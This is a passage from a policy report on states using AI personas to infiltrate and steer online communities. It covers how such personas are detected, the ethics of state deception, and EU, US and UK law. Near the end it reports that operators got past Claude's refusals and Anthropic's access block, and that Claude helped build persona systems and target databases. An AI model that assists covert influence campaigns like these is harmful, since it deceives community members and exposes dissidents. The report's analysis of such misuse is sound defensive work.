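Software can find patterns that people miss. When Yan and colleagues analysed the teams with two humans and one AI, their program identified the AI in 95% of them, compared with 33% for guessing. But the program was trained on conversations with the same kinds of agents and could rely on each team containing exactly one AI, advantages that a moderator doesn't have.

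Trokhymovych and colleagues show how much that matters. They had two open-weight models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, then trained detectors to tell the imitations from the users' own posts. They scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means always ranking an AI post as more suspicious than a human one. Existing detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.70. The best new one scored 0.97, but none exceeded 0.72 on posts by real Twitter bots. Those bots had revealed themselves in their posts, so they may be clumsier than a state's personas. A single short post contains little evidence, so a detector should do better when it averages its scores across all of an account's posts.

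Reported accuracy can also be too high when the real users in a test post less often than the bots, because a bot is easier to pick out among people who post once a month than among a forum's most active members. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that researchers should test detectors on real users who post as often as bots do.

Searching for coordinated groups avoids having to judge each account separately. Groups of AI agents may leave a pattern. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites research in which AI agents reproduced the coordination seen in real campaigns without human direction. AI comments also resemble one another more than real users' comments do. In simulated Reddit discussions, Chakraborty and colleagues measured an average similarity in meaning of 0.54 between comments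 from a generic model and 0.46 when the model played varied personas, compared with 0.23 for real users.

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, October 2026) is one of the most thorough tests of this approach. The researchers collected over a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran, then added AI-written campaigns to the data without posting anything on Telegram. They therefore knew exactly which channels were fake, which researchers studying real campaigns rarely know.

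Older methods each looked for one feature (identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting) and worked only on campaigns that had it. A method that compared the meaning of posts did much better, finding every campaign that promoted its message often, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

The same method largely failed on quieter campaigns. In the hardest case, the ten channels it ranked most suspicious usually included no fake ones. Catching 80% of the campaign's channels also meant flagging 16.6% of the real ones. With ten fake channels among 195 real ones, this would produce about 32 false alarms and eight correct flags.

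These errors also affected some political groups more than others. In that hardest case, the method flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A different method, based on shared vocabulary, flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels in the first weeks of the war between Iran and Israel. There were only eight Israeli channels, so the exact rates are unreliable, but a platform that relied on either method could have accidentally silenced one side more than the other. Real channels were most at risk of being flagged if they repeated the same sources as their allies.

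Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran the campaigns in a simulation where a model wrote every channel's posts, and all the detection methods failed. The ordinary simulated channels already resembled one another about 40 times as much as real channels did, so the campaigns did not stand out. Posts in real communities may also become more alike as more members use AI to write or translate them.

A detector designed for known propaganda will also miss most infiltrators, because a persona that joins a hobby group or an exile community to learn who its members are has little reason to post propaganda. VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online* reports that Two Six Technologies' models for finding pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X had an average precision of 86%, meaning that 86% of the accounts they flagged were inauthentic. But the study did not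 include deep-cover accounts that avoid mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine directly.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When personas are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly real people. Suppose that a community has 10,000 accounts, 100 of which are personas, and that a detector is right 95% of the time about both personas and real people. It would flag about 95 personas and 495 real people.

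| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Real people | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags, or about 16%, are correct. The detector wrongly flags a small percentage of real people, but they outnumber AI personas 99 to 1. For even half of its flags to be correct, it would have to clear about 99% of real people.

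The same detector would be much more useful in the forum imagined earlier, with 20 personas and 60 real members. It would flag 19 personas and three real people, so 86% of its flags would be correct. A precision figure such as Two Six's therefore doesn't apply to a community where fakes are rarer.

If moderators applied a second test of the same accuracy to the 590 flagged accounts, about 90 personas and 25 real people would remain flagged, so 78% of the remaining flags would be correct. This works only if the tests make different mistakes. Two programs that both judge wording would tend to wrongly flag the same people, so it is better to combine wording with technical evidence.

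If moderators banned everyone the first test flagged, 495 real people would lose their accounts, and some might lose touch with friends they could reach nowhere else. People who use AI to translate or correct their posts are among the most likely to be mistaken for AI personas. In an exile community, other members may take a flag to mean that someone works for the government they fled, and a wrongly accused member can't easily prove otherwise. The Chinese operators who filed thousands of complaints against a dissident could exploit an automatic system by reporting real critics as bots.

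Detectors can also wrongly flag people whom a campaign has persuaded. In the simulation by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, the detector's false positives included some ordinary channels that had picked up a campaign's message. A moderator who acted on such flags would punish people for believing a persona.

### What open-weight models hide

An open-weight model runs on the operator's own machines, so its developer has no logs to search. Such logs are the only source that regularly reveals an operation while people are still building it, and they can contain evidence of intent, such as the instruction to make the Kenyan posts look spontaneous. OpenAI learned about the Chinese cyber special operations, which reportedly relied on local models, only because one user also turned to ChatGPT.

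An operator who switches to an open-weight model loses little quality. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used one such model to write all their test campaigns. Even the developer of a commercial model has limited control over its use. The person behind the fake news in Bangladesh, for example, went through 29 Claude accounts.

Platforms can still see how accounts behave and where they connect from, whichever model wrote their posts. A company that rents computers to the operator may also hold useful records. Developers find misuse by examining private conversations, so a dissident, like a propagandist, may choose an open-weight model to keep the developer from seeing theirs.

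### Proof of personhood

A community could ask its members to prove that they are human instead of searching for fakes. In a proof-of-personhood scheme, an issuer gives a digital credential to each applicant after checking, for example by examining a passport or scanning an iris, that they are a real person who has not applied before. When the person joins a forum, their device produces a cryptographic proof that they hold a valid credential and have not already used it there. In a well-designed scheme, the forum does not learn the person's name and the issuer does not learn which forums they join.

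Requiring a different person's credential for each account would work best against large networks. IntelEye, which had about 1,000 working accounts, would have needed credentials from about 1,000 people. Some people would sell theirs, but buying them would probably cost more than buying accounts in bulk.

The credential would do little against a single infiltrator, because it shows only that a person holds the account, not that the person wrote the messages or described themselves truthfully. A German officer posing as an extremist would pass, and so would the operator who approached people in Syria, even with Claude writing the messages.

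Requiring a credential would also burden honest members. An Iranian exile would have to trust that nobody could ever connect the credential to a passport, and a flaw in the software might expose every member at once. People without documents might be unable to join. If each person could have only one account, someone whom a detector had wrongly flagged could not open a new one.

Governments also issue the passports that many such schemes would rely on. A government can produce a genuine passport for someone who doesn't exist, so a forum that accepts passports from every country has to trust all their governments, including the least honest. Iris scans would make it harder to invent people, but a province with 300 operators could still register 300 accounts, one for each operator. A state that needs only a few dozen well-placed personas would be little affected, and other members might trust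 those personas more because they had passed the check.

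## When a state may deceive an online community

Neither detectors nor identity checks can reliably keep a state's personas out of a community, so members depend heavily on the limits that governments set for themselves. Few people want a total ban. Most would accept the German officer who posed as an arms dealer to stop a kidnapping, but not the American accounts that attacked Chinese vaccines during a pandemic. Both used false identities, so people must be judging them on something else.

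### The case for permission

Police in most democracies may lie to suspects, and nearly every state employs spies. People who plan violence usually do so among those they trust, and would not discuss it with someone who admitted to being an officer. If an officer may deceive them in a bar, the same lie seems acceptable on Telegram, where the officer is safer.

In *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* (2022), the philosopher Cécile Fabre argues that spying can be justified, and is sometimes a duty, when it helps prevent serious violations of people's basic rights and is necessary, proportionate and likely to work. On this view, someone planning a bombing has no valid claim to keep the plan secret, so a lie that uncovers it does them little wrong. National advantage alone would not justify such a lie.

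Deception may also do less harm than the alternatives, which include raids, bans and, in war, air strikes. If Centcom's personas did disrupt the recruitment of suicide bombers, they may have saved lives without killing anyone.

Supporters also point out that rival states already use these methods. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, compares AI's effect on espionage to that of the internet. Its report *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) has an appendix on the competition and recommends using AI to assist human case officers, alongside legal safeguards. But rivalry is the weakest argument for allowing this deception. It can justify studying and exposing a rival's personas, and perhaps deceiving the people who run them, but not deceiving third parties, such as Filipinos who wanted to know whether a vaccine was safe.

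### The case against

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that someone who makes a false promise uses the other person merely as a means, because that person could not agree to such treatment. A state that uses a persona wrongs people in a similar way, even if all the persona's arguments are true. An exile who tells a persona about her brother's arrest, believing it to be a fellow exile, has not agreed to tell a government.

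The objection to deception is strongest when the state wants to change what people think. A false identity interferes with members' judgement by making them give an argument more weight than they would if they knew its source. The deception may also be unnecessary, since chatbots that people knew were AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

Citizens also can't contest what they don't know about. They can question a minister's speech, challenge a law in court or vote the government out, but someone who loses an argument to a persona doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

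Finally, a democratic government is supposed to answer to public opinion, and if it secretly writes some of that opinion, it answers partly to itself. Even personas that persuade nobody can have this effect if legislators mistake their posts for the views of voters. The problem remains even if the government means well, as Sunstein and Vermeule assumed in their proposal, because well-meaning officials also make mistakes and need to hear from people who disagree with them.

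### Secret operations under public rules

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed a test of publicity: a policy that affects other people's rights is unjust if announcing it would defeat it. Taken literally, this would rule out every undercover operation. Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) offers a more workable version, in which a democracy may use only deceptive practices that the public can debate and agree to in advance. One of her examples is the unmarked police car. Drivers don't know which cars are unmarked, but they know the police use them and can campaign against the practice.

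John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) supports a similar distinction. Rawls held that citizens should know and be able to accept the principles on which their institutions rest. Because this requirement covers principles and rules, a state could keep a particular operation secret, but not the kinds of operation it allows itself.

If a state published a rule allowing police to pose as extremists to investigate people they suspect of planning an attack, suspects would become more careful, but the method would still work and most citizens would probably accept it. A published rule allowing officials to pose as ordinary citizens to change other citizens' political views would not last, because people would object and start to distrust any stranger who agreed with the government.

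From 1968, officers of the Special Demonstration Squad, a secret London police unit, infiltrated mostly left-wing political groups, living under false identities for years. Some took the names of dead children or had sexual relationships with people they were watching. In 2023, a British public inquiry concluded that the squad's early work did not justify its methods, and that the unit would have ended quickly if the public had known about them.

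Publicity isn't enough to justify a policy, as Kant recognised, because a ruler strong enough to ignore opposition can announce an unjust policy and carry it out anyway. A government that jails its critics therefore can't justify its personas just by publishing the rules. Rules for deceiving foreigners are harder to justify because the targets can't vote on them, as when Americans debate whether their military may deceive people in Manila. People in Manila might accept a rule that protects everyone from violence, but they have no reason to accept one that serves only American interests.

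### Seven tests

These arguments suggest seven questions to ask about any operation, whichever state runs it:

1. Does a published law allow it and say who may approve it?
2. Is it aimed at particular people whom the state has evidence to suspect of serious harm, and not at a belief or an ethnic group?
3. Would an open or less intrusive method fail?
4. Does the persona mainly watch, or does it steer what people think and do?
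5. Does the agency limit the harm to bystanders, including members who are only there to talk?
6. Does someone independent of the agency check the operation, with access to the full record?
7. Will the people it affected eventually find out, and can they then get a remedy?

The table applies them to the main cases. It judges some entries from incomplete evidence.

| Case | Lawful authority | Specific target | Necessary | Watching, not steering | Bystanders protected | Independent oversight | Disclosure and remedy | Judgement |
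|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer posing as an arms dealer, Germany | Yes | Yes | Probably | Mostly | Probably | Courts | At trial | Acceptable |
| "Caleb" dating account, Michigan | Probably | Only people who wrote first | Probably | Mostly | Probably | Courts | At trial | Probably acceptable |
| Long-term virtual agents, Germany | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Partly | Unclear | Partial | Rare | Disputed |
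| Centcom personas against al-Qaida's recruiters | Probably | Partly | Plausible | No | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Disputed |
| Home Office campaigns with a hidden sponsor | Probably | No | Doubtful | No | Partly | Unclear | Only through journalists | Disputed |
| Search for informants in Syria, aligned with China | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | No | No | None known | None known | Aim disputed, conduct unacceptable |
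| Invented victim, a technique GCHQ taught | Yes, says GCHQ | Yes | Unknown | No | No | Yes, says GCHQ | None known | Unacceptable in ordinary law enforcement |
| Minneapolis police accounts | No | No | No | Partly | No | Only afterwards | Years later | Unacceptable |
| US campaign against Chinese vaccines | Possibly | No | No | No | No | Ineffective | Only through journalists | Unacceptable |
| Chinese operations against dissidents | None known | Yes, but for their speech | No | No | No | None known | None | Unacceptable |

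The answers should not be added up like a score, because an operation that targets people for lawful speech is wrong even if a judge approved it and the agency kept perfect records.

Reasonable people disagree about the German virtual agents because they give different weight to early warning and to the harm of state-written propaganda. A sensible compromise would let officers watch closed groups on fairly weak suspicion but require separate approval before they post anything hateful. The services would lose access to some groups as a result.

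The Home Office campaigns are harder to judge than they appear in the table, because they did not depend on invented speakers. But the government could have named itself as the sponsor. The mentors in the Counter Conversations project showed that openness was possible by approaching extremists directly. Fewer people might have listened, but they were entitled to ignore the campaigns because the government was behind them.

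Under the tests, the Chinese operator's aim in seeking informants in Syria has the same standing as Germany's would if it sought sources near a jihadist unit. But the Chinese operator's work also extended well beyond the armed group, to Uyghur journalists and businesses, and that counts against the operator.

### What AI changes

Agencies used to choose their targets carefully partly because officers' time was expensive. In the earlier cost example, a model could run 1,000 accounts for about $58 a day, so agencies can afford to run an operation without first asking whether it is necessary. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO, 2025), which oversees covert investigations, wants to know whether AI will let authorities investigate more people, and how it will change the intrusion on the privacy of those people and others.

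An AI persona may also hold conversations that no officer is following. An officer can notice that a supposed extremist is a lonely 15-year-old, or that a bystander is talking about suicide, and stop. A model may detect these things too, but it can't be held to account if it doesn't, and a supervisor who reads one conversation in 100 will miss most such cases.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. If a persona encourages a crime, the agency can blame the vendor's software, the vendor can blame the agency's instructions, and both can blame the model for doing something unexpected. The simplest solution is to hold the agency responsible for every message, as if an officer had written it. An agency that can't predict what its personas will say should not deploy them.

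AI could improve oversight in one respect, because software can log everything, while officers choose what to write up. Better records would be valuable even in Britain, which has elaborate checks. IPCO's *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office* reports that a court found IPCO, the High Court and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal had all been misled in a case about an MI5 informant. MI5 apologised, and the commissioner had already told it to improve its record keeping.

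Logs help only if the agency can't edit or delete them and inspectors have the time and tools to search them. A complete log of thousands of private conversations is also a surveillance database, so analysts looking for new targets should not have the access that inspectors need.

### The European Union's duty to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that it has applied since 2 August 2026. Their full text lists bots on social networks among the systems covered and adds that an AI agent must disclose whom it is acting for. In theory, these requirements would immediately expose most AI personas.

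The exceptions cover many of the personas discussed in this report. Providers need not disclose a system that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes. The Commission gives an "AI-undercover agent" as an example. The authorising law must specify the purposes and circumstances in which the system may be used, and it must protect third parties. Draft guidelines quoted in *Concerning Law Enforcement Exemptions in Draft AI Act Transparency Guidelines* would have extended the exception to private actors such as security companies, but the final version mentions only public authorities.

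Intelligence services have a broader exemption, because the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A German virtual agent run by a model would therefore probably fall outside it, and national law would then be the main limit.

The disclosure duty also has a gap for AI personas that people supervise. The European Commission does not count an exchange as direct interaction with an AI if a person properly reviews and sends each message, so an operator who does this could use an AI persona without disclosing it. The duty still applies if the persona replies by itself, even if a person could review its messages.

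Other parts of the Act may still apply. It bans AI that uses deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, but with the same national security exclusion. Rules for high-risk systems, which include some police profiling tools, will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

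The law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This may deter a company like Massive Blue from selling undisclosed personas to private clients in Europe, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service.

### American limits on covert influence

American law distinguishes between deceiving Americans and deceiving foreigners. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines a covert action as an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must approve it in a written finding and normally report it to Congress before it starts. The law prohibits covert actions intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media.

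But the definition excludes intelligence gathering, traditional law enforcement and traditional military activities. These rules therefore don't cover undercover police accounts or personas that Joint Special Operations Command might use to collect information from forums.

In December 2019 Congress exempted secret military influence campaigns from the rules on covert action by classifying them as traditional military activities. Section 1631 of that year's defence act, reproduced with the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor*, affirms that the military may conduct clandestine information operations to defend the United States, its allies and its interests, even where there is no fighting. *Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA* (Chesney, 2019) explains that many of these operations would otherwise look like covert action. The military's campaign against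 Chinese vaccines began a few months after the act passed.

The replacement checks are weaker. The Pentagon briefs congressional defence committees every quarter, and Chesney thought it was probably a mistake not to require faster notice of sensitive operations. Congress has since required written notice within 48 hours after a commander's new influence plan goes into effect, and the notice must include the plan's audience, methods and cost. The president does not have to sign a finding, and neither provision requires the messages to be true.

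The ban on influencing American opinion covers only covert action, so it does not directly apply to these military operations. A separate law bars the Defense Department from spending money on unauthorised propaganda inside the United States, and the U.S. Code requires the department to manage the risk that Americans will see material meant for foreigners. That risk is hard to avoid on a global platform, particularly if the personas write in English or Spanish.

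Executive Order 12333 restricts intelligence agencies from secretly participating in organisations inside the United States. It generally forbids them to use secret participation to influence what an organisation or its members do. The exceptions are lawful FBI investigations and groups made up mainly of foreigners who appear to be acting for a foreign power.

### Can a program be a British covert source?

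In Britain, an undercover officer or informant counts as a covert source if they build or use a relationship to obtain information secretly, under the Home Office's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources revised code of practice* (2022). An authorising officer must believe that the operation is proportionate and that it is necessary on a listed ground, such as national security or preventing crime. The authorising officer must also consider the effects on bystanders.

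Under the code, setting up a false online profile, following people and liking their posts do not normally count as forming a relationship, but joining a chat room to draw information from a criminal group probably does. If several people share a persona, the authorisation must identify each of them.

Independent approval is more limited. A local council needs a magistrate's permission to use a covert source, but police can usually approve their own undercover officers and then notify the Investigatory Powers Commissioner within seven days. IPCO's *Covert human intelligence sources* says IPCO inspectors also examine undercover police operations before any renewal. The UK government's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources* says different people must manage and authorise a source, so that no officer can approve an improper operation unnoticed.

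A program does not fit the definition of a covert source, which covers only "a person". The Scottish Government's *Covert human intelligence sources* uses "he or she". The better interpretation is probably that the officer who deploys the program is the source and forms the relationship through it. Otherwise an agency could avoid the rules by having a program conduct the conversation, although the person at the other end would suffer the same intrusion. The Home Office accepts that secretly manipulating a relationship may interfere with the right to private life even if no private information is exchanged.

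That interpretation still leaves gaps. An authorisation that names one officer contains little that applies to a program holding 500 conversations, few of which the officer reads. The code also treats each like and follow as trivial, which makes sense for one officer but not for 1,000 accounts used to make an opinion look popular. It covers sources who obtain or pass on information, so a persona that only argues with people may not be a covert source. Intelligence agencies have other legal powers for such work, with their own approval rules.

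So far, the overseers are mostly gathering information and offering guidance. In its spring newsletter, IPCO (2025) announced a framework to help officials judge whether using an AI model is proportionate, but said the framework does not replace the legal test. Parliament could settle the matter by stating that an authority needs the same permission for a program as for an officer, with a limit on the number of conversations.

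### Human-rights law

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to hold opinions without interference. Unlike freedom of expression, this right has no exceptions. The UN committee that interprets the treaty has said that voters should be able to form opinions free from "manipulative interference of any kind". Iran, Russia, Britain, Germany and the United States have all ratified the treaty, but China has only signed it.

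It is hard to decide when persuasion becomes interference. Threatening someone until they recant is clearly interference, unlike running an openly sponsored advertisement. A persona that gives honest arguments under a false name falls between these cases, and the treaty does not define where interference begins. The guidance is clearest on lies. In a 2017 declaration, four international experts on free expression, including the UN's, said that states should not spread statements they know to be false. The declaration isn't binding, but the vaccine campaign plainly violated it.

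The European Convention on Human Rights gives people a more practical way to seek a remedy. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998) that undercover officers had made a trial unfair by inciting a crime instead of investigating in an essentially passive way. In 2021 Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal found that police had violated the rights of Kate Wilson, an environmental activist whom an undercover officer had deceived into a relationship. Wilson could bring the case only because other activists had exposed the officer. People deceived by an AI persona depend even more on the state to tell them, because there is no officer whose face they might recognise years later.

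### AI companies as a limit on states

AI companies sometimes stop a state where no court can. Emirati officials writing speeches for the UN faced little risk under European or American law, but Anthropic could ban the account. Company rules also apply before an operation begins, when most legal remedies are not yet available.

Refusals have had mixed results in the published cases. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT, and the operators behind the Malaysian platform and the search for informants in Syria got much of what they wanted from Claude despite its refusals. These models were better at recognising incriminating wording than the harmful purpose of a project. But operators who gave up after a refusal are less likely to appear in a threat report, so the published cases probably understate how effective refusals are.

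In other cases, the models mostly complied. Before Anthropic banned the three Iranian operations, Claude had helped them build campaign plans, systems of personas and databases of targets that included opposition figures. The operations also produced hostile material about the Bahá'ís, a persecuted religious minority. The operators got around Anthropic's block on access from Iran by using foreign phone numbers and disguising their location. People producing material for Russian state media had Claude write headlines, captions and scripts, some of which went on air. Each request resembled ordinary newsroom work, which shows why a model needs to consider who is asking and why.

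Companies may also be less willing to restrain their own governments, which can be customers as well as regulators. In 2024 Anthropic announced that it would let selected government agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, while keeping its ban on disinformation campaigns. This distinction is defensible and close to the one between watching a community and steering it. But a private company drew it, and the people being analyzed can't vote on it or appeal it.

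A usage policy is therefore a useful extra barrier but a poor substitute for law. It can change without a legislature's approval, and it does almost nothing in practice to restrain an agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, as the operators of China's campaigns against dissidents reportedly did.
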